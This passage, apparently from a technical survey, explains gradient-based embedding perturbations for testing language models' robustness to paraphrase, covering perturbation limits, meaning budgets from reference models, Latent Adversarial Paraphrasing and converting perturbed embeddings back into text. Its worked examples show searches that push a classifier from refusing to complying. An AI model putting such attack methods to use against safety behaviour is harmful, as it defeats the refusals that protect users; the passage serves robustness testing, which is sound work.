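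Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari define the margin of a linear classifier as the perpendicular distance from the embedding to the boundary, which equals the size of the score when the weights have length 1. For example, if the weights are (0.6, 0.8) and the embedding (1, 0.5) has a score of 0.5, the margin is 0.5. A step of that length directly against the weights reaches the boundary at (0.7, 0.1), and no shorter step reaches it. A step of the same length that reduces only the first number reaches (0.5, 0.5) and leaves the score at 0.2. One at right angles to the weights reaches (1.4, 0.2), where the score is still 0.5.

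Suppose the search takes steps of 0.2 with a limit of 0.6. The score falls to 0.3, then 0.1, then −0.1, and the decision changes at the third step. With a limit of 0.4, the third step would make the perturbation 0.6 long, so the projection shrinks it back to 0.4. The score then stays at 0.1 however long the search runs, because the limit is smaller than the margin.

One large step would have worked as well here, because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a real model, the gradient changes as the perturbation changes, so the search has to recalculate it at each step. After the perturbation reaches the limit, it can still move along the surface of the ball towards points with higher loss.

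### What the settings do

Starting from zero, K steps of length α can reach a distance of at most K × α, so if this is less than ε, the limit ε has no effect. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), a comparison of defences against word substitution, found that with its step size fixed, a limit of 1 was equivalent to no limit. If the steps are too long, the search keeps overshooting and landing on the edge of the ball. Each additional step also requires another forward and backward pass through the model.

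A search can run for a fixed number of steps or stop soon after it crosses the decision boundary. *Improving robustness of language models from a geometry-aware perspective* (2022) describes training methods of both types. For a test, stopping early gives a smaller perturbation, which is probably easier to turn into a faithful paraphrase. But if the point is only just past the boundary, replacing it with real words may move it back across, so it can make sense to continue for a few more steps.

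The tester also decides which tokens may move. If 25 tokens equally share a limit of 1 on the total length of the perturbation, each can move by 0.2, because the squares of the lengths add up to 1. If each token has its own limit of 1, the total length can reach 5. Moving a single token is a search for a word swap and can't represent a change in sentence structure. The gradient also helps the tester see which tokens matter, since a token with a large gradient strongly influences the loss. "Preference Instability in Reward Models" uses the gradient to choose which positions a language model should rewrite. A test of rewording should keep the system prompt and the formatting markers fixed, because the user doesn't write them.

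It is less clear which layer to perturb. Input embeddings are closest to the text, and a perturbed embedding can be compared with those of real tokens. Hidden states have no such reference table, and by the middle of the model each one already mixes information from several tokens. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) aimed to protect models against failures that developers had not identified, without examples of inputs that cause them. They argue for perturbing hidden states because these contain compressed and abstract versions of the concepts a model uses. A perturbation of a hidden state might therefore find a weakness that would take many coordinated word changes to expose, but it is harder to turn into a sentence.

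Recent papers often perturb several layers at once. "Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators" perturbs the embedding layer and layers 8, 16 and 24, with 16 steps and a limit of 6.0 on the perturbation's length. "Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations" (2026) perturbs four layers between about 20% and 90% of the way through the model, with eight steps and a limit of 2.0. Both papers give a learning rate of 0.001. If that were the length of each step, 16 steps would cover at most 0.016, and the perturbation would never reach the limit of 6.0. The real distance depends on how the software scales the gradient, so a tester should record the perturbation's final length as well as its limit.

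How strict a limit on the perturbation's length is also depends on the layer. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, put the same multiple-choice questions into 12 templates with the same meaning and compared the hidden states. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, the distance between two versions of a science question grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones, while the gradients shrank. In this model, a perturbation of length 2 would be larger than the effect of a real rewording in the early layers, but only a small fraction of it in the late ones.

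### How far to trust the gradient

The gradient describes the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of a point. Liu and Chu use it to estimate how much the log-probability of the correct answer can differ between two prompts:

|change in log-probability| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

Here Δh is the difference between the hidden states of the two prompts. If the gradient has length 2 and the hidden states are 0.1 apart, the log-probability should change by at most about 0.2. The inequality holds exactly only if the model is linear between the two points, and Liu and Chu acknowledge that this approximation may introduce errors.

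*What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) gives an idea of how large such errors can be in a model that generates text by gradually removing noise from lists of numbers. The paper uses the gradient to turn each token's margin into a radius within which the model's choice of token should stay the same. This radius predicted changes better than the margin alone in all nine settings where the comparison was possible. However, 27 of 198 perturbations shorter than the radius (14%) still changed the token. A tester can therefore use the gradient to decide where to look, but still has to run the model in a region before declaring it safe.

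The same study compared gradient directions with random ones. In five of 11 settings, random perturbations never changed the token. In two, perturbations along the gradient changed it every time.

Any test should compare the perturbations found by gradient search with random ones, because a large enough push in any direction will break a model. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses a strict version of this comparison when it attacks GPT-2 by swapping tokens. For every swap that the gradient selects, it also tries a random token in the same position and measures the effect of both. The equivalent for embeddings is to add a random vector of the same length to the same tokens. If random vectors change the behaviour as often as those found by the search, the perturbations are too large.

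Even in a well-controlled test, a successful perturbation may not correspond to any sentence. Zhu and colleagues therefore call an adversary that perturbs embeddings strictly stronger than one that edits text.

### The inner loop of Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing

In Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, the training method Fu and Barez built around their "continuous paraphrases", an inner loop uses gradients to find a perturbation for each request while the model's weights stay fixed. An outer loop then trains the model to answer well despite the perturbation. Fu and Barez had seen that the worst paraphrases tended to lie far from the original request, so the inner loop searches for a point far from the request rather than one that harms the model's answer.

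A distant point could easily represent a different request, so the search needed some way to preserve meaning. Fu and Barez reasoned that a paraphrase shouldn't greatly change the model's loss on a good answer to the original request. Let J₀ be the loss on this reference answer without a perturbation and J_δ the loss with one. The inner loop then tries to

maximise ‖δ‖ subject to |J_δ − J₀| ≤ ε

In this formula ε limits the change in loss, not the length of the perturbation. The permitted region is no longer a ball and may have any shape. Since there is no simple formula for the nearest permitted point, the projection step doesn't work. Fu and Barez instead use a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as an adjustable price for breaking the constraint:

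F(δ, λ) = −‖δ‖ + λ(|J_δ − J₀| − ε)

The search updates the perturbation to reduce F and updates λ to increase it. When the loss has changed by more than ε, the bracket is positive, so λ rises and gives the constraint more weight. When the change is within the limit, λ falls and the perturbation can grow more freely.

The updates follow from differentiating F. The gradient of ‖δ‖ is δ / ‖δ‖, a vector of length 1 that points away from the original request. If the perturbation has raised the loss, a step of size α that reduces F is

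δ ← δ + α(δ / ‖δ‖ − λ∇J_δ)

The first term pushes the perturbation outwards, and the second pulls it towards points where the reference answer is more likely. If the perturbation has lowered the loss, the sign of the second term reverses. To keep λ positive, Fu and Barez update its logarithm. The slope of F with respect to log λ is λ times the bracket, which gives the second update, with a step size β:

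log λ ← log λ + βλ(J_δ − J₀ − ε)

The published update leaves out the absolute value. A perturbation that makes the reference answer much more likely therefore breaks the constraint but lowers λ, so the penalty weakens when it should strengthen.

In the two-number example, such a search would move at right angles to the weights, because the score doesn't change in that direction. After a distance of 10, it would reach (9.0, −5.5), where the score is 5.4 − 4.4 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as at the start. It would never cross the decision boundary, even though the boundary is only 0.5 away from the starting point in another direction.

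In Fu and Barez's measurements, the constraint seems to have had little effect on distance. On Llama-3-8B, the perturbation grew steadily to a length of about 0.35 over eight steps, whether ε was 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10, and the multiplier stayed close to 0.1 throughout. The number and size of the steps apparently determined the length. In Llama-2-13b-chat, the worst real paraphrases lay roughly 10 to 35 from the original requests. Comparing figures from different models is rough, but the continuous paraphrases seem to have moved only a few per cent as far as real ones. The constraint may still have affected their direction, since models trained without it did worse.

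### Why this loop cannot serve as a test

The constraint in Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing treats unchanged behaviour as evidence of unchanged meaning, so it assumes what a test of rewording should check. A faithful paraphrase that made the reference answer much less likely would be the kind of blind spot a tester wants to find, but it would violate the constraint, and the loop would avoid it.

A perturbation can also satisfy the constraint while changing the meaning. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics?" have the same answer, so a model might give "Paris" nearly the same probability after both, and they would then count as paraphrases by this measure.

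Neither problem rules out using the method for training, where the perturbations only have to be useful. But a robustness test based on it would make almost any model look stable, because the search keeps only points where the loss has barely changed.

To look for failures, the objective and the constraint have to trade places:

maximise J_δ − J₀ subject to D(δ) ≤ B

D(δ) is the distance from the original request as measured by a separate reference model, and B is the meaning budget. The Lagrange multiplier still works, but it now puts a price on changes of meaning:

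F(δ, λ) = −(J_δ − J₀) + λ(D(δ) − B)

The search now favours perturbations that make the reference answer less likely. It no longer uses the target model's own behaviour to measure meaning, but its result does depend on how well the reference model measures meaning. If several very different answers would be acceptable, the tester should replace J with a loss that measures the failure directly, such as the difference between the losses of a refusal and a compliant response.

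### Sensitivity tests that never produce text

Some tests perturb only the embeddings and report the model's sensitivity as the result. Zhu and colleagues, for example, compared training methods by the largest increase in loss they could find near each input. Such a measurement can rank models or flag doubtful answers, but it doesn't identify a wording that fails.

*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) uses sensitivity to small perturbations to detect factual errors that a model makes confidently. Many error detectors compare a model's answers to repeated runs of the same question, so they miss errors that the model makes every time. Liew and colleagues suggest that a model learns a well-supported fact from many contexts, so small changes to its weights barely affect the answer. Such changes should have more effect on an error memorised from a few examples.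 They argue that perturbing the input embeddings has approximately the same effect as perturbing the weights, and is easier.

Their method has three stages. The model first answers a question such as "Who directed Inception?", and a separate program picks out the key name in the answer, here "Christopher Nolan". The method then adds random noise to every number in the question's embeddings. Finally, it calculates the gradient of the loss on the name, once without the noise (g) and once with it (g′). These are gradients with respect to the weights of the model's last layer, whereas the searches above use gradients with respect to the embeddings. The score is

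S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′))

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. A high score means that the gradient is large and that the noise turns it in a different direction, which Liew and colleagues take as a sign of an error. The method treats the model's own answer as the label, so it doesn't need to know the correct one.

The researchers isolated confident answers by sampling five responses to each question and keeping the questions where the responses agreed. They measured how well the score separated wrong answers from right ones using the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The table compares their method with the best of six alternatives on each set of questions.

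| Model | Questions | Embedding sensitivity | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | TriviaQA | 0.698 | 0.687 |
| Llama-2-7B | SQuAD | 0.737 | 0.622 |
| Llama-2-7B | Natural Questions | 0.702 | 0.675 |
| Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.719 | 0.695 |
| Llama-3-8B | SQuAD | 0.782 | 0.664 |
| Llama-3-8B | Natural Questions | 0.766 | 0.761 |

The method came first every time, but by a wide margin only on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Its lead also depends on how the researchers judged answers. On the full sets of questions, it ranked first in all 12 combinations of model and dataset when they compared answers with the reference by meaning, but in only six when they compared shared words.

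These results probably don't measure sensitivity to small changes in the input. At the default setting, the noise added to Llama-3-8B had about 14 times the norm of the embeddings, so it must have obscured most of the question. Noise a hundred times weaker gave the same AUROC on TriviaQA, 0.813. Liew and colleagues conclude that the difference between facts and errors is visible at every scale.

Another of their experiments suggests a simpler explanation. They replaced the noise with changes to the prompt's text and got similar results with an empty prompt (0.815) and with the irrelevant remark "I just drank a coffee" (0.809), but worse results with paraphrases (0.762). If it hardly matters how the input changes, much of the signal may come from ‖g‖, which the method calculates before adding any noise.

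The theory has some direct support. For 50 facts and 50 confident errors, the researchers measured how sharply the loss curves when the weights change. On average, the curvature was 2.5 times as large for the errors, and it correlated strongly with the score (0.855). But Liew and colleagues warn that the method could flag rare facts as errors, since these may also depend on memorisation.

Liu and Chu's inequality gives a measure more closely related to rewording, because they calculate it from pairs of real prompts. For each of 11 models, they averaged the right-hand side, ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖, over the layers and compared it with an existing score for sensitivity to prompts. Within each family, models with a larger average were more sensitive. But each family contained only two or three models, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

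## Limiting the perturbation so that meaning is kept

A search for perturbations that make the target model fail will drift away from the original meaning unless it limits the change in meaning. A separate reference model measures this change, because the target model's own distances are unreliable in the cases the test is meant to find.

### Why the target's own distances are a poor guide

Two embeddings can be close in the target's space even when their meanings differ greatly, as when Miyato's classifier placed "good" next to "bad". But a region small enough to look safe may contain almost no text. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured this with two small classifiers that take sentence embeddings as input, one recognising questions such as "Are you a robot?" and the other recognising medical queries. They drew a cube around each sentence's embedding that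 let every number change by up to 0.005. They then altered the sentences slightly, mostly with typos, dropped or repeated words and changed tenses. Only 1.95% of the altered robot questions and 0.09% of the altered medical queries fell inside any of the cubes. Cubes ten times as wide contained 38% and 28%.

A separate program tried to prove that each classifier gives the same label to every point in a cube. It succeeded for 89% and 98% of the small cubes, but only 0% and 5% of the wider ones. Almost all the regions where the classifiers were proven stable therefore contain hardly any rewordings.

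A region can also contain sentences that differ in meaning from the original. When Casadio's team asked a chatbot to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the other party is human. If its embedding falls close to the original's, a proof that the classifier gives both sentences the same label shows that it mislabels one of them.

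The main objection to using the target's distances is that they reflect the target's errors, and a better embedding space would not change that. If the target responds to a harmless rewording as if it were a different request, the two versions will probably lie far apart in its hidden states, so a limit on that distance would stop the search from finding the failure. If the target barely distinguishes two requests that differ in meaning, the same limit would let the search move from one to the other. A reference model also makes mistakes, but it is less likely to make the same ones. When the two models give conflicting results for a rewording, at least one is wrong, and the tester can find out which.

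### How far away the worst paraphrases lie

Fu and Barez's measurements in Llama-2-13b-chat suggest that a tight limit on distance in the target's embedding space would exclude many of the worst paraphrases. They embedded each request as the hidden state of its last token after layer 20 of 40, and used a reward model to score the responses on 19 qualities, including helpfulness and safety. For each of the 100 requests, they picked the paraphrase with the lowest-scoring response and measured its straight-line distance from the original.

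That distance had a Spearman correlation of 0.36 with the drop in score. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and is 1 when they agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Here, one ranking accounts for about 13% of the variation in the other (0.36 squared). If both quantities followed bell curves, then for two requests picked at random, the one with the more distant worst paraphrase would have the larger drop about 62% of the time, against 50% by chance. With only 100 requests, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.52.

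The correlation also compares different requests, each represented by a single paraphrase that had already done badly. It therefore doesn't show whether the most distant of ten paraphrases of one request tends to be the worst, which a tester choosing among them would want to know.

Fu and Barez's evidence that the worst paraphrases are unusually far from the original also relies on comparing two different kinds of distance. They compare the distance from the original to its worst paraphrase with the average distance between any two paraphrases. GPT-4 drafted all the paraphrases, so they may share a style and be closer to one another than to the original, regardless of the responses they produce. A fairer comparison would use the distance from the original to each of the ten paraphrases.

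*Hallucination-R1* embedded each question together with its answer and found that the paraphrases that caused factual errors lay further from the original than those that did not. However, a wrong answer is different text and would itself increase this distance, so the result gives little evidence about whether the distance between the questions alone could have predicted the error.

### Measuring one rewording in two models

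Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work out how far a search can move the target's representation of a sentence while a reference model limits the change in meaning. Their smooth substitute for paraphrasing is like a set of dials, each gradually rewording the sentence in one way. One dial might make the tone more casual, and another might turn a statement into a question. The list of numbers u gives the dial settings, and u = 0 is the original sentence.

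A small turn of a dial moves the embedding of the sentence in both models. For each model, a table of slopes called a Jacobian records how fast every number in the embedding changes with every dial. If T is the target's table and R is the reference model's, a small setting u moves the two embeddings by Tu and Ru. The squared lengths of these movements are

‖Tu‖² = uᵀAu, with A = TᵀT

‖Ru‖² = uᵀBu, with B = RᵀR

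The superscript ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. A and B each have one row and one column per dial, so they are the same size even when the two models' embeddings are not.

From here on, η stands for the meaning budget, because B now names a matrix. The search tries to make uᵀAu as large as possible while keeping uᵀBu at or below η². What it can achieve depends on the largest possible ratio of the two:

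λ_max = max (uᵀAu / uᵀBu)

λ_max is the largest generalised eigenvalue of A and B, meaning the largest λ for which Au = λBu for some nonzero u. The target's representation can move by at most η√λ_max. The bound has a square root because A and B give squared lengths. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that relabelling, rescaling or mixing the dials doesn't change λ_max.

In an example with two dials, T = diag(3, 1) and B = diag(1, 4), where "diag" lists the numbers on a matrix's diagonal and all other entries are zero. Turning the first dial by one unit moves the target's embedding by 3 and the reference model's by 1. Turning the second by one unit moves the target's embedding by 1 and the reference model's by 2, the square root of 4. A is then diag(9, 1), and the ratios for the two dials are 9/1 and 1/4, so λ_max is 9. With a budget of 0.1, the search can turn the first dial by 0.1, which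 moves the target's embedding by 0.3. If it uses the whole budget on the second dial instead, it can turn that dial by only 0.05, which moves the target's embedding by 0.05.

### From movement to a changed decision

A large movement of the embedding inside the target model is harmless if it doesn't change the decision. The last step of many classifiers, the readout, multiplies the embedding by a list of weights w and adds a constant, so only the part of the movement along w changes the score.

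To find the largest change in score, rescale the dials so that a turn of one unit always costs one unit of meaning. The permitted settings then form a ball, and the best step follows the gradient, as in an ordinary gradient search. The length of the gradient after this rescaling is √Σ_w, where

Σ_w = wᵀ T B⁻¹ Tᵀ w

and B⁻¹ is the inverse of B. The score can change by at most η√Σ_w. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call the smallest budget that can change the decision the attackability-adjusted margin, Z. It equals the ordinary margin γ divided by this sensitivity:

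Z = γ / √Σ_w

The table continues the example with three readouts and a margin of 0.2.

| Readout w | √Σ_w | Largest change in score with budget 0.1 | Budget needed to cross a margin of 0.2 (Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.84 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.4 |

All three inputs have the same ordinary margin of 0.2, but the last needs six times the budget of the first to change its decision. The worst-case movement of 0.3 exceeds this margin, so a tester who knew only λ_max could not rule out a change of decision for any of the readouts, even though the readout (0, 1) is safe at this budget.

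The middle row shows why a gradient search should account for how much each dial changes the meaning. With the readout (0.6, 0.8), the slopes of the score for the two dials are 1.8 and 0.8. A search that follows these slopes until it reaches the limit on change in meaning changes the score by 0.16. The same turn changes the meaning twice as much on the second dial as on the first, so rescaling the dials to correct for this makes the slopes 1.8 and 0.4. The search then turns mostly the first dial and changes the score by 0.18. The difference would be larger if the dials' effects on meaning were less equal.

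A language model that writes text has no single readout for a behaviour such as refusing, so w can instead be the gradient of the behaviour's score with respect to the hidden state. This w is valid only close to the original request.

### Tests on a financial classifier

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the theory on FinBERT, which labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. They used a small Sentence-BERT model as the reference. They drew 200 sentences whose sentiment all human annotators had agreed on, and kept the 190 that FinBERT labelled correctly. Each sentence's margin was the difference between the correct label's score and the next-highest score.

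There are two versions of the dials. In the soft-token version, each word of the sentence becomes a mixture that starts as 99.99% the original word, and 32 random dials shift weight towards other words. This works only because both models use the same vocabulary. The real-text version, which covered 185 sentences, uses paraphrases generated by a program. A median of 35 paraphrases per sentence remained after filtering, and each became a dial that moves the original sentence's embeddings in a straight line towards the paraphrase's embeddings.

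The readout-specific sensitivity Σ_w was always below λ_max. The theory guarantees this, so it only confirms that the computation is correct. The size of the gap is more informative. The median ratio of λ_max to Σ_w was about 110 with soft tokens and 30 with paraphrases. Both quantities are squared, so the worst-case movement was about 11 times the movement that affects the label with soft tokens, and about 5 times with paraphrases. FinBERT's representation moves most easily in directions that hardly change the label it assigns. Limits based on λ_max were therefore almost useless for declaring sentences safe, since even at very small budgets they could not rule out a label change for any sentence.

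Z did much better at identifying fragile sentences. For each sentence, the researchers recorded the smallest distance at which a real paraphrase changed FinBERT's label. Z had a Spearman correlation of 0.58 with this distance. They also used Z to predict which sentences had a label-changing paraphrase within the median paraphrase distance, with an AUROC of 0.91 (guessing would give 0.5).

These figures probably overstate how well Z would predict failures on new wordings. The dials came from the paraphrases, so Z was computed from the same paraphrases whose labels it was then used to predict. The paper also doesn't report how well the ordinary margin γ predicts failures on its own. Sentences close to the decision boundary should be easier to flip anyway, so it is unclear how much the two-model geometry adds.

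The correlation covers 184 sentences that flipped, out of 185, but the paper's separate search over the same paraphrases changed the decision for at most 39%. This discrepancy is unexplained, though the two counts may define a flip differently. The researchers recommend using Z to rank sentences by fragility, not to predict the exact distance at which one will fail, and the evidence supports only the ranking use.

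### Where the linear approximation breaks down

Z was lower than the actual flip distance for every sentence. The calculation assumes that each dial keeps moving the target at its initial rate, but in the soft-token version the movement levels off because a mixture of words can't shift any further once other words have replaced the original.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari perturbed the embeddings in the direction that should change the score most and compared the predicted change with the real one. The prediction was close up to a perturbation budget of about 0.03, but none of the paraphrases was closer to its original than about 0.25, roughly eight times as far. The theory is therefore accurate only at distances where the test found no text, though closer paraphrases may exist, since filtering had removed near-duplicates.

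Even 0.03 may be too high. The comparison started from mixtures with only 42% of their weight on the original words, because when nearly all the weight was on those words, the approximation failed at budgets far smaller than the change made by any real paraphrase.

The error also depends on how strongly the reference model responds to the perturbation. For small budgets, the error grows in proportion to η² / β, where β is the smallest eigenvalue of B and measures the model's response to the change that affects it least. A budget of 0.1 allows a turn of at most 0.1 if β is 1, but up to 1 if β is 0.01. The target's initial slopes may no longer hold after a turn that large, so a tester should use Z mainly to decide which requests to search first.

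### Directions the reference model cannot see

The limit doesn't constrain a dial that moves the target but not the reference model, so the search could turn that dial indefinitely and λ_max would be infinite. In the example, this would happen if B were diag(1, 0) instead of diag(1, 4). A readout of (0, 1) would then have a Z of zero, whatever its margin.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari avoid this by adding a small number ν to every entry on the diagonal of B, so that moving any dial uses some of the budget. They set ν to a thousandth of the average diagonal entry. With B = diag(1, 0), ν would be 0.0005, and a margin of 0.2 would need a budget of about 0.0045. If ν were ten times as large, the budget would be about 0.014. The answer is now finite, but for this dial it is determined by the tester's choice of ν rather than by meaning. They report that their FinBERT results stayed stable when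 ν was up to ten times smaller or larger, which suggests that such dials did not dominate those results.

A perturbation that leaves the reference model's embedding unchanged uses none of the budget, which is appropriate if the meaning is also unchanged. An ideal reference model would give identical embeddings to "What color is the tray?" and "Which color is the tray?", and a target model that treated them differently would not be robust to rewording. But if the perturbation changes the meaning and the reference embedding stays the same, the budget does not limit that change. The geometry does not distinguish the two cases, and a search for the most movement in the target per unit of budget favors both.

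Reference models do miss important changes. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a filter meant to detect when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same thing. The filter compared sentence embeddings and flagged a rewrite if their cosine similarity fell below 0.60. It flagged none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" in an instruction about patients with chest tightness, and had a similarity of 0.9608.

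A stricter threshold would not have fixed the filter, because the scores of broken and faithful rewrites overlapped almost completely. Broken rewrites scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, and faithful ones between 0.869 and 0.993. In one set of texts, every change from "must" to "should" scored as more similar to the original than every faithful rewrite did. Changes to quantities were nearly as hard to catch.

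Frias explains this by the number of words that change. Reversing an instruction often means changing one word, while restating it faithfully in fresh words replaces nearly all of them. In his texts, reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original, and full restatements shared about 6%. Similarity scores closely follow the share of words in common, so a small meaning budget makes the search favour light edits, which include many reversals.

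When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words, the two best of nine model configurations distinguished them fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. Some embeddings therefore contain the information needed to separate the two, but a single similarity threshold doesn't extract it reliably. Using one of the better models in the filter did not help, because real rewrites aren't matched for the number of shared words. The study had only ten pairs in each category, labelled by one person, so the exact figures are less certain than the pattern.

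Embedding similarity can also miss a change in meaning when the sentence is long. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a long sentence about research grants, one saying that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their SONAR embeddings had a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the two sentences raised the similarity to 0.98.

A reference model can also react too strongly to harmless rewording. *PTEB* (Frank and Afli, 2025) used a language model to paraphrase nine sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, then measured how well five embedding models reproduced the human ranking. Scores fell by 3.9 points out of 100 on average, and by 10.5 on one set. Larger models were no more stable. Within one family, the smallest model lost 4.2 points and the largest 5.0. Some of the loss may come from real changes of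 meaning, since four language models, including the one that wrote the paraphrases, rated their similarity to the originals at only 4.2 to 4.7 out of 5 on average. Where the reference model overreacts, the search rejects faithful paraphrases as too different in meaning, and so misses the ones that cause failures.

Before the search, a tester can compare candidate reference models by checking whether each one places a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives an example with the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". A model that places the negation closer would be a poor choice. Similar triples with changed doses, names and obligations would test the meanings that matter for a particular application. Combining two reference models also helps, because if the tester adds their matrices B together, a direction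 is left unconstrained only when neither model detects a change along it.

### Choosing the budget

Published thresholds usually take the form of a cosine similarity, while the geometry uses distance. For embeddings of length 1, the conversion is

distance = √(2 − 2 × cosine similarity)

The table gives several figures on both scales. These figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different embedding models, which spread texts out differently.

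| Cosine similarity | Distance | What lies there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9996 | 0.03 | Limit of the linear approximation in the FinBERT test |
| 0.97 | 0.25 | Closest paraphrases in the FinBERT test |
| 0.96 | 0.28 | "Withhold the study drug" and "Administer the study drug" |
| 0.85 | 0.55 | Threshold for keeping paraphrases as training data |
| 0.825 | 0.59 | Threshold for attacks on image-marking models |
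| 0.60 | 0.89 | Alarm threshold of the filter that Frias tested |

On this rough comparison, a budget large enough to include the nearest FinBERT paraphrases would nearly include the reversed drug instruction. The two thresholds commonly used for paraphrases would easily include it.

The 0.85 threshold comes from *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-written text that learns partly from paraphrases. In preliminary experiments, lower thresholds let through rewrites that changed the meaning, and higher ones removed useful variety. Zinkovich and colleagues chose 0.825 for their attacks after testing several thresholds on pairs that people had labelled as paraphrases or non-paraphrases. At that threshold, precision was only 0.671, so about a third of the accepted pairs were not paraphrases. They also used other filters, but a tester who relied on the threshold alone would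 report many false failures.

Neither number can be safely reused with another reference model, or even for another kind of rewording. In Frias's data, the best threshold for pairs that shared many words differed from the best threshold for pairs that shared few, typically by 0.26 and in one case by 0.56.

Setting the budget from texts like those in the test makes more sense. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari express theirs as a fraction of the median distance between a sentence and its real paraphrases, so a budget of 1 means a typical amount of rewording. A tester could also measure the distances from a sentence to versions with deliberately changed meanings. If most of these versions lie further away than the paraphrases, a budget between the two groups will exclude most changes of meaning. If the groups overlap, as they did for Frias, no single distance will separate them.

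Real paraphrases can set the shape of the limit as well as its size. Casadio's team drew boxes around the embeddings of a sentence and its rewordings. The boxes were wide in directions where rewording moves the embedding a lot and narrow in others. They contained more unseen rewordings than cubes, which allow equal movement in every direction, and the classifier's stability was easier to prove within them.

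When no limit on the perturbation separates faithful paraphrases from sentences that change the request, a fairly generous limit is usually better than a strict one. People or other models can later reject sentences that change the request, but they can't recover faithful paraphrases that the limit kept the search from reaching. The number of failures depends strongly on the limit, so a tester should report that number at several limits and name the reference model used to measure them.

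## Turning a perturbed embedding into a readable sentence

A search through embeddings ends at a list of numbers. Real text that replaces this perturbed embedding will almost never have exactly the same embedding, because almost no list of numbers corresponds to text. The classifier that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, and models of its type give each token an embedding of 768 numbers. Splitting the range of every number in half would divide the space of possible embeddings into about 10²³¹ regions, so nearly all of them contain no token.

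### Snapping to the nearest token

The simplest method replaces each perturbed embedding with the token whose embedding is closest. In the earlier two-number example, three steps of 0.2 took the search from (1.0, 0.5), where the classifier refuses, to (0.64, 0.02), where the score is −0.1 and it complies. Which token replaces this perturbed embedding depends on the vocabulary.

| Nearest token | Distance from the perturbed point | Score of the token | Result |
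|---|---|---|---|
| (0.65, 0.05) | 0.03 | −0.07 | The failure survives |
| (0.75, 0.10) | 0.14 | 0.03 | The word changes, but the classifier still refuses |
| (1.0, 0.5), the original | 0.60 | 0.5 | The text is unchanged and the failure disappears |

Small perturbations usually lead to the outcome in the last row. A perturbed point snaps to a new token only if that token is closer to it than the original token is, so the new token must lie within twice the perturbation's length of the original. In the earlier example of 25 tokens sharing a limit of 1, each token moves by 0.2 and can only be replaced by one within 0.4 of the original. If no token has a neighbour that close, the whole sentence snaps back to the original. A neighbour that is close enough may be an antonym, as with "good" and "bad".

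With a larger perturbation, every token may change at once. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) describes the output of such attacks as word salad. Later attacks replace the most influential tokens one at a time and stop when the model's decision changes, but this doesn't guarantee readable text either. One of them, TYC, changed "hard to deal with" in a complaint about a business to "tantrumming to marker with". HotFlip changed it to "ginko to deal with".

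Xu and colleagues tuned several attacks until each lowered a classifier's accuracy on short reviews from 97% to about 75%, then compared the altered reviews with the originals. On a scale where identical texts score 100, the average sentence similarity was −8 for TYC, 38 for HotFlip and 84 for TextFooler, which swaps in synonyms. TYC's reviews were also the most effective against a second classifier not used in the attack. This is probably a bad sign, because a gibberish review has no sentiment for any classifier to recognise.

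### Learning a distribution over tokens

Snapping chooses the words after the search has finished, so the search can't account for how they read. GBDA, the method that Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) present in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, uses the vocabulary throughout the search. For each position in the sentence, it stores one adjustable number per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities, and the model receives the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by probability. This average changes smoothly with the numbers, so the search can follow the gradient.

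The average may still not match any word. In the two-number example, a mixture of 90% of the token at (0.65, 0.05) and 10% of the original is at (0.685, 0.095) and scores −0.013. A linear classifier's score for a mixture is the weighted average of its scores for the tokens, so a mixture can make the classifier fail only if at least one of its tokens does. Real models aren't linear, so a mixture can make them fail even if none of its tokens would.

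GBDA reduces this problem by adding random noise to the numbers θ before each step and dividing by a temperature T:

probability of token j = exp((θⱼ + noiseⱼ) / T) / Σ exp((θᵥ + noiseᵥ) / T)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If two tokens have the values 2 and 1 after the noise is added, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, but 99.995% and 0.005% at a temperature of 0.1. A low temperature therefore keeps each mixture close to a single token, while the noise changes which token that is between steps.

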